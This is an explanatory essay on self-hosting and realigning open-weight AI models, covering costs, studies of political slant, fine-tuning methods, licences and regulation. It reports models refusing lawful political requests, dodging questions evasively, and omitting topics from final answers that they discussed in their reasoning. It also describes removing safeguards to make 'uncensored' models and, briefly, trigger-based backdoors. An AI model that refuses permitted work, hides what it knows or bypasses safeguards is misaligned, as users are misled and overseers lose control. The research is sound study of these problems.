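This gives her a text chat on one computer. A commercial assistant also searches the web, reads documents, remembers earlier conversations and works on her phone. To add these features, she would have to install and connect more software, then fix it when an update breaks something. People used to a finished product may find this harder than starting the model.

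Running one of the largest models at home is much more work. According to Apple, four connected Mac Studios can share their memory and answer up to three times as fast as one. But somebody has to divide the model among them, keep their software compatible and find out which machine has failed when the answers stop.

### From a working assistant to a fine-tuned one

You can change a model's instructions in a minute, but changing stances that come from its training requires fine-tuning. Training a model normally needs far more memory than running it, because the computer also stores how to adjust each parameter and a record of earlier adjustments. A common setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so fully retraining a 27-billion-parameter model takes around 432 GB of memory.

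Hobbyists mostly use a cheaper method. They freeze the original parameters and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter, that modifies the model's behaviour. If they also store the frozen parameters at 4 bits each, they can often train a model of this size on one or two good graphics cards. Apple provides free software for fine-tuning on its computers.

People without suitable hardware can rent graphics cards, usually priced per card per hour. If one card cost $3 an hour and a run on a thousand short examples took five hours, the run would cost $15, and ten attempts would cost $150. Rates vary with the card and the market, but computing can be one of the cheaper parts of a small job.

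Preparing the examples takes much longer. Writing a thousand questions and answers herself, at five minutes each, would take the owner 83 hours. She could have another model draft them, but then her model might pick up that model's leanings along with its style. She also has to keep some questions out of the training set, compare the old and new models on them, and check that the new one can still do everything else she uses it for. When a better model comes out, she can reuse the examples but has to repeat the training and testing.

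Anyone who can install a program can probably run a small model. Retraining one well requires some understanding of how training works, and the patience to test the result. This matters for the argument from consent, because the option open to more and more people is running a model with its developer's values.

### What gets in developers' way

Mozilla and the research firm SlashData surveyed 1,494 developers in May 2026. All of them were adding AI to their applications, so they were far more skilled than the average ChatGPT user. The table shows the difficulties they reported with open models, and each developer could name several.

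| Difficulty | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance concerns | 26% |
| Ongoing maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Difficulty evaluating or comparing models | 18% |
| Difficulty fine-tuning or customising | 18% |
| Difficulty integrating with existing systems | 18% |
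| Insufficient documentation or learning resources | 17% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

Poor performance is tied for the least common difficulty, and each difficulty affects less than a third of developers. The figure for fine-tuning may understate how hard it is, since developers who have never tried it have no reason to complain about it. Answers also varied by region, with 39 percent of developers in South Asia mentioning security, privacy or compliance, compared with 18 percent in Greater China.

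SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 51 percent of developers who use open models have them running in a finished product, compared with 63 percent for closed models. Among professional developers, the share rises from 54 percent at small businesses to 73 percent at large enterprises for closed models, but only from 53 to 57 percent for open models. SlashData argues that if money or expertise were the problem, large companies would do much better with open models too. It concludes that the tools for running open models need to improve.

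This is plausible but not conclusive. Large companies may attempt harder projects with open models or impose stricter checks on them, which could cancel out the advantage of having more experts. Many of the developers surveyed probably also use open models through a host, so the figures don't separately measure how hard it is to run one's own machine. But Mozilla finds that developers who gave up on open models differ from those who stayed mainly in how often they mention operational problems. The two groups differed little on cost and compliance.

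Small businesses put open models into products almost as often as large ones, which suggests that an organisation doesn't need to be large to benefit from them. But even the smallest businesses the survey compared employed developers, while a household usually has nobody whose job is to keep the assistant working.

### Who can do what

The next table combines these prices and skills for four approximate categories of user. All four can use a hosted open model if they are willing to depend on a host.

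| User | What they can run themselves | What they can change | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | A small model, if their computer already has enough memory | The standing instructions | An afternoon of setup, and fewer features than a commercial assistant |
| Hobbyist | A model of about 30 billion parameters on a machine costing roughly $1,700 to $2,500, or up to 200 billion with 128 GB | Instructions, and behaviour through small fine-tuning runs | The hardware, many evenings, and a lag of around ten months for the smaller models |
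| Small firm | A model of about 400 billion parameters on a $9,499 machine | The same, with an employee or contractor who knows how to train and test models | Staff time, which can easily exceed the subscriptions the firm saves |
| Large institution | The largest open-weight models, on hardware costing about $90,000 or more | Much of the model's behaviour, through repeated retraining of the kind Thomson Reuters has done | A permanent technical team, and a lag of roughly three to six months |

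## Can the person who leaves change what the model values?

Someone who runs a model at home no longer depends on a provider's service, but she starts with a model somebody else trained. If she dislikes how it treats a subject, a short instruction may change that. If it doesn't, she can retrain the model. She may still miss leanings she never thinks to look for.

### What comes with the download

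The problem is easy to see in political refusals. China requires AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for traces of such restrictions in ten models: four from American companies, four from Chinese companies, and two small open-weight models (Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B).

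The researchers wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some were about expressing an opinion and others about organising people. Each request had three versions, one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. Only the names of the cities and the government differed between versions.

The Chinese-developed models refused the version of a request set in China substantially more often than the version set abroad. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the people would be supporting the government. Earlier research found the same priority in Chinese social media censorship, which often leaves criticism up but removes posts that could bring crowds together. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models more often dodged the request instead of openly refusing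 it, which a user could easily miss.

This evidence is fairly strong because each model is compared with itself. A model that is cautious about everything would refuse all three versions equally. Comparing Chinese models directly with American ones gives much weaker evidence. The gap between the two groups was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests, but shuffling the models' nationalities at random produced a difference at least that large 24 percent of the time. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

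Someone thinking of self-hosting needs to know how many of these refusals are in the weights. Liu and colleagues could not separate those from restrictions in a company's serving software, and they counted blocks by a company's content-review system as refusals. But the extra refusals about China also appeared among the open-weight models, so at least some of them are probably in the weights.

An audit of DeepSeek shows what the difference can look like to a user. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) used the company's own API to ask DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics that the Chinese authorities had censored. Twelve topics produced only an error message or an empty reply. On another 72, the model discussed the topic in its written reasoning, but its final answer contained none of the topic's keywords. Neither happened with 20 unrelated topics,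 such as the 2023 fires on Maui.

The error messages appear to come from a filter, which a user would avoid by running the weights herself. The 72 evasive answers are harder to explain, because the model may have learned to avoid the subject or the company may have changed something between the reasoning and the answer, and Qiu and colleagues could not fully tell which. Anyone with access to a self-hosted copy could ask it the same questions and see which evasions remain.

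### A model can stop refusing and keep its slant

Many people who want a freer model download an "uncensored" version, which a volunteer has altered so that it no longer refuses requests. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko (2026) tested whether such versions also lose their political slant, using the status of Taiwan as the test case. Ko teaches at National Taiwan University and sits in Taiwan's parliament, the Legislative Yuan, and so has a political stake in the answer.

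The test used two models, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt from the American company NVIDIA and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next from China. Ko compared each original with an uncensored version. All four were heavily compressed so that each could run on a single graphics card.

Each model judged 22 pairs of statements. In most pairs, one statement fitted the position of Taiwan's government and the other fitted Beijing's. Sixteen pairs concerned Taiwan's sovereignty, three concerned the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square, and three were controls about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. Ko presented every pair in English, in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and in the Simplified characters used in mainland China. The two Chinese versions had the same wording because software had converted one set of characters into the other.

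The models had to answer yes or no to each statement in three phrasings. Ko then calculated:

*pair score = average probability of "yes" to Taiwan's statement − average probability of "yes" to Beijing's statement*

A score of +1 means the model always accepts Taiwan's statement and rejects Beijing's, and −1 means the reverse. At 0, it doesn't distinguish between them. The subtraction cancels any general tendency to say yes. The table shows the average score on the sixteen sovereignty pairs.

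| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, uncensored | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, uncensored | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, uncensored, with a four-sentence instruction | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |

The original Qwen refused in 23 of 27 answers to open questions about 1989, while the uncensored version, which had its refusals removed, refused in none. Qwen's score on the three Tiananmen pairs also rose from about zero to between +0.42 and +0.67. But when asked whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, the uncensored version still answered yes with a probability of 0.77 in Traditional characters, 0.80 in English and 0.98 in Simplified. It also kept using Beijing's names for the events of 1989, such as "political turmoil", as though they were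 the usual ones.

Bolt's slant hardly changed. The uncensored version mainly became more likely to answer yes, whichever side a statement favoured. When asked in Traditional Chinese characters whether Taiwan is a country, it said yes with a probability of 0.51, up from 0.22. It also became more likely to say that Taiwan belongs to China, so the increase doesn't indicate a change of position.

For Bolt, the choice of characters mattered far more than the refusals. The original model accepted "Taiwan is part of the PRC" with a probability of 0.91 in Simplified characters, 0.06 in Traditional ones and 0.03 in English. Trouble reading Simplified Chinese doesn't explain the gap, because all four models scored at least +0.92 on the control pairs in every version.

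The most likely source is the models' training text. Ko examined 740,000 pages from a public collection of Chinese web text. Among the pages that mention Taiwan, those in Simplified characters were 3.7 times as likely to contain Beijing's political vocabulary. Neither model necessarily learned from this collection, but a model trained on similar pages could pick up the association without anyone at NVIDIA intending it. NVIDIA also lists some post-training data that it generated with models from Chinese developers, but it hasn't published anything that shows whether this data affected the answers. A model's owner may therefore inherit leanings from several companies, including some not named on the download.

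Ko's scale treats the position of Taiwan's government as the correct end, and Ko admits that "a reference answer is a position". A reader in Beijing could reverse all the signs without changing the main result, which is that a model can answer every question and still show the slant of its maker or of the data its maker trained it on.

### How far an instruction goes

The last row of the table shows the easiest remedy. Ko gave the uncensored Qwen a four-sentence standing instruction. In it, Ko told the model that it was assisting a user in Taiwan, and that Taiwan is a sovereign state which elects its own president and legislature and has not been under Beijing's jurisdiction since 1949. Ko allowed the model to explain Beijing's claims but not to state them as fact, and specified which language to answer in. The sovereignty scores rose almost to the maximum, and the difference between Traditional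 and Simplified characters nearly vanished. The scores on 1989 also rose, to between +0.82 and +0.90, although Ko didn't mention 1989 in the instruction.

The instruction supplied many of the facts the test asked about, so the result mostly shows that the model follows what its owner tells it. Ko expects that an instruction asserting the opposite would have worked as well. Following instructions is good enough for many owners. The woman who wants a direct answer about abortion could instruct the assistant to give its position to everyone who asks, then check whether it does.

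Instructions are easier to override than training. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave small models a personality through instructions, then asked them to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. The models often reverted to the manner of a generic helpful assistant. This is a serious weakness for a company whose customers may try to break its assistant's character, but it matters much less to someone who wrote the instruction herself and doesn't want to override it.

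Some values may also resist instructions. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used survey questions to measure models on ten broad values that psychologists use to compare people, such as achievement, security and tradition. For two small models, they predicted the lightest intervention that would shift each value. From lightest to heaviest, the options were an instruction, written reasoning before the answer, fine-tuning and a new round of pre-training. They expected an instruction to be enough in most of the 20 cases.

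They then tested their predictions on a different set of questions, and 14 of the 20 were right. All 12 predictions that an instruction would work were correct, but an instruction also changed four of the five values that they thought would need fine-tuning. The paper is also inconsistent about power, the value people place on status and control. It describes power as too deeply rooted for instructions to change, but elsewhere reports that an instruction raised one model's power score from 0.44 to 0.85.

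Tradition, which covers respect for custom and religion, is the clearest case of a value that is hard to change. One model changed only with fine-tuning, and the other barely changed whatever the researchers tried. There is therefore some evidence that values can be hard to change, but less than the paper suggests. An owner who wants a more religious assistant might find that even a good instruction changes little.

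### Which kind of training moves a stance

If an instruction fails, the owner has to fine-tune the model. She can use either of the methods developers use in post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on sample answers, and preference training trains it on comparisons between a better and a worse answer.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, compared the effects of the two on political and moral stances. They started with four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families that had not yet had any post-training. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration, and collected five answers to each question. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The researchers averaged these probabilities by topic and measured how far they moved:

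*drift = average probability of a stance after training − average probability before*

Supervised fine-tuning had large effects early in training. The researchers used two popular sets of examples meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach politics. WildChat consists of real conversations with an older version of ChatGPT, and about 72 percent of its answers on these topics were neutral. Training on it raised the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the training. Alpaca consists of artificial examples, 67 percent of which took a supportive stance. Training the same model on Alpaca instead made it 15 points more likely to support immigration and hardly more likely to be neutral.

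Preference training on two standard datasets changed stances much less. With the first dataset, none of three common methods moved any stance on abortion by more than 13 points. However, two of the methods raised support on climate change by 20 and 27 points. The changes were generally small because the better and worse answers in these datasets usually differ in style or length but take much the same position, so the model learns little about which position to prefer.

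To test this explanation, the researchers had a larger model write two opposing answers to each of 9,453 questions. One of the three methods, direct preference optimisation, now made the Llama model 53 points more likely to support immigration. This method worked best when it reinforced the model's existing leaning, and only partly worked in the other direction. A second method moved the model by no more than two points in either direction, because it penalises any departure from the model's earlier behaviour.

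An owner who wants different stances should therefore choose examples that take those stances, or pairs of answers that really disagree. Polite answers that avoid the question will teach a model to do the same. However, most owners start with a finished assistant, while Bhatia and colleagues started with models whose stances nobody had yet set. Overwriting an assistant's existing stances could be harder, and supervised fine-tuning can also make it lose abilities.

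### Writing a character from scratch

Maiya and colleagues started with three small models already trained as assistants, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, which an enthusiast could run at home. They gave each model 11 personas. Some were about tone, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Three had more to do with ethics: a loving assistant, one that puts humanity's flourishing first, and a malicious one that hides harm in helpful-sounding advice.

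The method has three steps:

1. The researchers wrote a constitution of about ten statements for each persona, in the first person. The humorous one includes a promise to tease people gently while staying respectful.
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of questions with the constitution in front of it. The small model answered the same questions without it. Direct preference optimisation then trained the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
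3. The small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts reinforced the new persona.

The third step made the persona more durable. The researchers began some conversations with an answer from the original assistant, then asked the retrained model to continue. They measured how reliably a classifier could recognise the persona in the continuation, with 1 as a perfect score. The three models scored between 0.66 and 0.84 after the first two steps, and between 0.86 and 0.95 after the third.

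Asking a model to describe its own values is unreliable, so the researchers measured what they call revealed preferences. They offered the model two random traits from a list of about 150, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without saying which. Another model read the answer and judged which trait it showed. After 25,000 choices, the researchers could rank the traits by how often the model favoured them, as chess ratings rank players by their results.

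Before training, the three models had fairly different preferences. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44, where 1 means the same order. After the researchers trained all three on the loving constitution, it rose to 0.87. The document had largely replaced three companies' ideas of how an assistant should behave. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to realign a model, but the measure covers manner and temperament and provides little evidence about political positions.

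The damage to the models' abilities was mostly small. With the flourishing persona, Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 67.4 to 64.1 percent, which is within the margin of error. Qwen gained more than ten points on one common-sense test but lost about seven on a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The malicious persona did much worse, as expected, since its constitution told it to mislead people. Llama's score with that persona fell from 59.2 to 41.9 percent on a school science test.

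The researchers stress that their method changes an assistant's manner more than the content of its answers. When asked where to buy steroids, their caring, casual and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style. Someone who finds her assistant cold could fix that this way, but the woman who wants a straight answer about abortion might still be refused, though more warmly, unless her constitution and training questions dealt with such subjects directly.

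The model that wrote the preferred answers also shapes the result, along with the constitution. That model, GLM 4.5 Air, comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. An owner who copies the method could replace Meta's leanings on some subjects with Z.ai's, and she couldn't tell that from reading a constitution about kindness.

### What an institution can do

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news services, has realigned much larger models. A team of at most 36 engineers and scientists retrained two of Alibaba's open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B and Qwen3.5-397B (Chen, Parker and colleagues, *Thomson*, 2026). They used at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips at once, and the work took three months from the first experiments with the larger model.

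The larger model's final training run took three weeks and cost under $450,000 in computing, less than a four-hundredth of the estimate for training Gemini Ultra from scratch. But that was only about 1 percent of the company's total development cost of roughly $40 million, which included staff, outside experts, suppliers and failed experiments. Most of the money was spent over more than three months on research and tools the company can reuse. Another institution could save some of that by copying the published method, but it would still need people who know how to use it.

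The company produced two series of models. The Snowdon series, which it developed with Imperial College London, differs from Qwen only in its values. The Thomson series has further training in law, tax, journalism and research. The cost figures are for Thomson, so an institution that wanted only new values could presumably spend less.

The team took the new values from the Public AI Constitution, which members of the public can help write and anyone may adapt. The realignment had two stages. In the first, the team edited the model's weights directly to weaken its tendency to give slanted answers on sensitive subjects. Software tried many edits and kept those that changed the model's other behaviour least.

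The second stage used direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers that differed in substance. Experts questioned an early model on disputed political, historical and social subjects, and on ordinary ones such as coding and medicine. They corrected each answer to fit the constitution, and the training taught the model to prefer the corrected version. Three open models produced more pairs by rewriting other answers under the constitution's guidance, and an AI judge discarded any that were outdated or evasive. The team avoided a separate round of supervised fine-tuning because it had found that such a round makes finished models forget too much. Using preference training is consistent with Bhatia and colleagues' finding that it can change a model's stances when the paired answers clearly disagree.

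Chen and colleagues first tested Snowdon with questions about international disputes. On a scale of 0 to 100, both sizes scored roughly 75 points higher than the Qwen models they came from. Their general ability scores changed by no more than a point, and their refusal rate for unsafe requests fell by only 0.8 percentage points. In these tests, the models answered without reasoning first.

When the models did reason before answering, the results were more mixed. The next table gives their scores for political neutrality and for resisting testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Higher scores are better.

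| Model | Political neutrality | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, the smaller original | 78.5 | 89.2 |
| Snowdon-1.1-Small, new values only | 91.5 | 87.7 |
| Thomson-1.0-Small, further training | 98.5 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, the larger original | 51.5 | 95.9 |
| Snowdon-1.0-Large, new values only | 85.3 | 78.8 |
| Thomson-1.0-Large, further training | 97.3 | 93.4 |

Both sizes became more neutral, especially the larger model, which had started out less neutral. But the larger Snowdon also became much easier to provoke, and its score on a separate robustness test fell from 66.7 to 42.2. The further training that produced Thomson repaired most of the damage. An owner who stopped after changing the values might have a fairer model with weaker safeguards, including the ones that protect other people. She wouldn't notice unless she tested for it, since the model's general ability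 would seem unchanged.

People who can't afford to retrain a model can download a different one, which can change as much as retraining the first and takes an afternoon. In the company's comparison, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B scored 91.5 for neutrality without any realignment, the same as the smaller Snowdon. A model's country of origin doesn't determine its score. Among large Chinese models, GLM-5.2 scored 91.0, Kimi K3 33.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 31.3.

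These scores come from the company's own tests, which reflect its idea of a fair answer. A church, a trade union or a political party might want an assistant that openly takes its side rather than a neutral one. The same method could probably produce a partisan assistant with a different constitution and different experts, but the results don't show how well it would work. The team calls alignment with its constitution an aspiration and doesn't claim the models always follow it.

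### What the owner cannot check

An owner can use training to replace the leanings she knows about, but she will have more trouble with those she has never seen, because the developers of most open-weight models don't publish their training data. Chen and colleagues list their lack of control over the Qwen models' training data among the limits of their approach.

Some researchers think that a model with such a gap in its history shouldn't count as independent. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "fully open and sovereign" only if anyone could rebuild it using public data and methods. A model built on open weights doesn't qualify if the original data or training method is secret, however much its new owner has retrained it. Thomson wouldn't qualify, although its makers describe it as a route to sovereign AI.

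Lin's team, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, trained its own models from scratch with a handful of graphics cards. The models only sort search results by relevance, so they can't replace an assistant. Even for these models, the team accepts standard collections of web text as a starting point, since nobody could trace every page back to its author.

Chen and colleagues reply that independence comes in degrees. They expect to build each new generation of models on their own previous one, and argue that after a few rounds it will hardly matter where the first model came from. This is persuasive for skills, which they test constantly, but less so for values, because people don't train out a leaning they haven't noticed, and it can pass from one generation to the next.

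Testing can reveal such leanings, but it covers only what the tester thinks to ask. NVIDIA tested Bolt for unwanted bias only in English. In English, Bolt firmly rejects the statement that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, but in Simplified characters it can accept the same statement with near certainty. Bolt's answer also depends on the wording. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", Bolt's probability of a yes in Simplified characters fell from 0.91 to 0.23.

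Asking a model a question only once can be misleading. In a pilot, Ko asked each model 15 questions once each. The uncensored Bolt answered in Traditional characters that Taiwan is part of China, while the original answered that it isn't. Ko took this as a sign that refusal training had been hiding a pro-Beijing stance. The full study showed that the original's answer had been close to a coin toss, at 0.42, and that the uncensored version had reached 0.60 mainly because it answers yes more often to everything.

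An owner can learn more by asking more than one question. The woman in the abortion example could ask her model the question several times in different wordings and in every language she uses, posing sometimes as a conservative and sometimes as a liberal. She could also pair opposing statements, as Ko did. She would learn a good deal about how the model handles abortion, but nothing about how it handles vaccines or Kashmir. To cover as much ground as Bhatia and colleagues, she would have to judge 2,750 answers. If she used another model to judge them, she would be relying on that model's standard of neutrality.

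Inspecting the files doesn't settle the question either. Ko compared each uncensored model with its original, block by block, and found changes only where the people who altered it had said to expect them. In Bolt, 100 of 843 blocks of parameters differed. This rules out tampering elsewhere in the file, but it doesn't show what the changed blocks do. As Ko notes, a model retrained only within those blocks would pass the same check.

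A developer, or a stranger who shares an altered copy, could also secretly train a model to act differently when its input contains a particular name, phrase or date. The owner would see this only if one of her tests happened to include the trigger. Bolt's response to Simplified characters works in much the same way, although probably nobody planned it.

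## How secure is the option?

A user who has chosen, retrained and tested a model will want to keep it, and nobody can easily take away the copy on her disk. But she will eventually want a better one, and it is much less certain that companies will keep publishing models worth switching to. For many users, the value of self-hosting will depend on whether companies do.

### Taking back a downloaded model

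A model is a file that works without contacting its developer. To take it away, a government would have to outlaw possession, find out who had copies and search their computers, and it could do this only within its own borders. Developers can't do much through licences either. Apache 2.0, which covers many smaller models, grants an expressly perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence. A developer that writes its own licence can end the rights of anyone who breaks the terms, but only if it learns of the breach.

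Download sites and hosts can drop a model, so stopping people from getting a copy is easier than taking away one they already have. Someone who has the file still needs a program that can run it. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Amazon Ergo* that llama.cpp, which many home users rely on, did not support Amazon's new model the day after its release. Anyone who hopes to use a model for years has reason to keep a copy of a program that runs it, in case later versions drop support.

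The alternatives improve while the copy stays the same. At the pace Mozilla measured, closed models would handle tasks about 20 times as long after two years. A programmer would probably have stopped using the old copy by then. The woman who wanted a direct answer about abortion could keep hers longer, because it could still explain the moral arguments in 2030, though she would have to supply any recent court rulings.

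### Why companies publish weights

Many people, companies and governments want open models, but demand alone doesn't fund their training. The researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that "supply is fully dictated by economics". He thinks nobody yet knows which business strategies can support giving weights away.

Developers are trying several ways to make money from open-weight models. Z.ai uses free weights to attract customers to its paid service. A permissive licence spreads the model widely, and some people who try it end up paying Z.ai to run it. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai earned 86.5 percent of its revenue from its developer platform, according to *免费的代价*, an analysis on the Chinese technology site TMTPost.

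Moonshot would rather have other companies run its models and give it a share of the proceeds. In August it was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of what they would earn from Kimi K3. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, sells custom work. It trained its open M3 model further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic text for HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

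Amazon (2026) says customers told it that open weights put them in control of their AI. But The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) points out that Amazon also gains if those customers pay it to host the model on its own chips.

All these strategies share the weakness that the money goes to whoever runs the model. By mid-2026, Chinese models handled more than 60 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, but 钛媒体 says their developers did not earn comparable income from it. Z.ai can afford to be generous only while enough customers prefer its service to those of rival hosts running the same weights.

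Lambert expected Chinese developers to run into funding trouble first, possibly before the end of 2026, and weaker models to follow three to nine months later. There was little sign of this by September. Moonshot had raised more than $3.5 billion in July, and its annualised revenue had tripled to $300 million between March and mid-June. However, raising money doesn't make a company profitable, and investors may lose patience with companies that give away their main product.

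The number of suppliers could also fall while demand grows. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that users adopt only the most successful open models, and expects this to push many small and medium-sized developers into niches or other businesses. He doesn't think supply will disappear. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running it for millions of people, so if one country stopped releasing models, another could fund and publish its own. He also expects new sources of funding as governments and companies recognize the risk of depending on one supplier.

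### Alibaba closes a flagship and Amazon opens one

A developer can quickly reverse a decision to publish weights, as Alibaba did in 2026. In August it published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first open-weight release from its top line of models. On 16 November it launched the successor, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that customers can use the model only through Alibaba's programming interface and apps. People who had downloaded Qwen3.8-Max still had their copies, but they had no right to Qwen4-Max's weights.

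Two weeks later, Amazon published Ergo, a model for programming and other work by AI agents. In Amazon's own tests, it beat every other American open-weight model on all seven coding benchmarks, though Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead on most of the public ones. The independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Ergo 38 points and Kimi 47, according to Cornelißen. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing, you could still run your own model, but the loss would be real. Ergo would probably be the best open model left, and by Raschka's measure the lag behind closed models would rise from about three months to about six.

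Few households will run Ergo, since its smallest official version is 626 GB and needs at least four of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips. Households depend more on small models, whose supply looks safer. A post on a Korean forum for AI developers, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), notes that Alibaba still plans to publish smaller versions of Qwen4. Small models bring developers to a company's products without giving away its best work, so the company has reason to keep publishing them even if it keeps its flagship private. Institutions that rely on large models have more to worry about. Thomson Reuters built its larger models on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Alibaba may not publish the next one of that size.

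### What the licences forbid

A developer that wants to earn more from open weights can also keep publishing them under a different licence. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), compares the terms that Chinese developers were using in August. The table adds Ergo's terms. "Group revenue" means everything a company and its affiliates earn over twelve months, including revenue unrelated to the model.

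| Model | Licence | Who needs the maker's agreement | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash | MIT | Nobody | Copies must include the licence |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Nobody | Copies must include the licence and mark changed files |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Hosts with group revenue above $20 million | The largest products must display the name Kimi K3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba's own | Hosts and sellers of coding or office assistants, with group revenue above $50 million | Specialised products such as translation tools don't count as assistants |
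| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax's own | Sellers of products that earn more than $20 million a year | Smaller commercial products must carry a label, and their makers must notify MiniMax |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon's own | Hosts with group revenue above $20 million | A use policy applies to everyone |

These limits are aimed at companies like Microsoft. A start-up that earns $19 million a year from hosting Kimi K3 needs no agreement, but a cloud company with billions in revenue needs one before it can sell any access to the model. SiliconFlow, China's largest independent seller of hosted models, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025. People who run Kimi K3 privately and firms that fine-tune it for their own staff also need no agreement. The limits could still affect users of hosted models, since a host that has to give Moonshot a share may charge more or drop the model.

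Licence terms keep changing. In April MiniMax banned all commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission, then relaxed the rule for M3 two months later. Alibaba instead tightened its terms with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the small model that Ko tested. Any company, however little it earns, needs permission to host the model commercially or sell an AI work assistant based on it. 虎嗅网 compares this to how the database companies MongoDB and Elastic tightened their licences after cloud companies hosted their free software for profit.

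Only Amazon's licence for Ergo clearly imposes the kind of usage rules that providers set for their services. It allows people to fine-tune, change and sell the model, but its use policy forbids deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards and requires human oversight when Ergo helps with decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law. Cornelißen reports that versions without the safeguards were on Hugging Face within a day, and that using one breaks the licence.

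How much this matters for someone who objects to a model's values depends on what counts as a safeguard. A refusal to help with a cyberattack surely counts and a refusal to take a side on abortion probably doesn't, but removing every refusal at once removes both. Amazon couldn't see this happen on a private machine. A business takes a bigger risk because an employee or auditor might report it. Hugging Face would also have a reason to take down the altered version if Amazon complained. Someone who wants to be free of the maker's rules as well as its service would do better with a model under an MIT or Apache 2.0 license.

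### Whom the law binds

Governments could restrict the supply further. The table lists the main rules and proposals in the United States, China and the European Union as of December 2026.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Whom it binds or would bind |
|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | Voluntary, and reportedly exempts open weights | Makers of leading closed models that agree to take part |
| US measures against Chinese models | Under discussion | Hosts, government suppliers or other businesses, depending on the measure |
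| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Not law | Makers |
| China's export controls on AI | Draft | Chinese makers and other exporters |
| EU AI Act | In force | Makers, hosts that offer a chat service, and anyone who retrains a model on a very large scale |

None of them is aimed at a private person who runs a model for herself. They would affect her mainly through what developers publish and what hosts are willing to run.

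### The United States

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 5 August 2026) reported, citing three unnamed people, that the government's new framework for testing advanced models would not apply to open-weight models. The White House had not published the text. The framework concentrates on the most capable American models, which are closed. If open models are exempt because they are less capable, the government may drop the exemption once one catches up.

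The administration has since become more demanding. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which also describes approval before release as the administration's current approach. The August exemption is therefore a weak guide to how officials would treat a very strong open model in 2027.

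Chinese models face a separate set of threats. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) summarises an Axios report from July on what officials had considered:

- Putting Chinese developers on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts dealings with foreign companies.
- Issuing official warnings about the security of Chinese models.
- Making American hosts guarantee the security of the Chinese models they run and accept liability if attackers compromise them.
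- Using procurement rules to steer government purchases towards American models.

Officials had also drafted rules against Chinese open models under supply-chain security laws, but colleagues who worried about innovation blocked the rules. Several of those colleagues have since left. One source told Axios that the aim was now something "slower and more durable" than a ban.

The Entity List mainly controls what Americans may supply to a listed company, so its effect on someone who downloads a published file is uncertain. Liability for hosts could affect ordinary users more. A host that was liable for every Chinese model might drop them all, which would remove most of the popular open models. People with their own machines could keep running them, but those who use a hosted model because they can't afford a machine would lose access. Lambert thinks an outright ban on open models is impossible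 in practice, because another country would release them and Americans would get them anyway. He is probably right about determined users, but most people won't look for a foreign copy.

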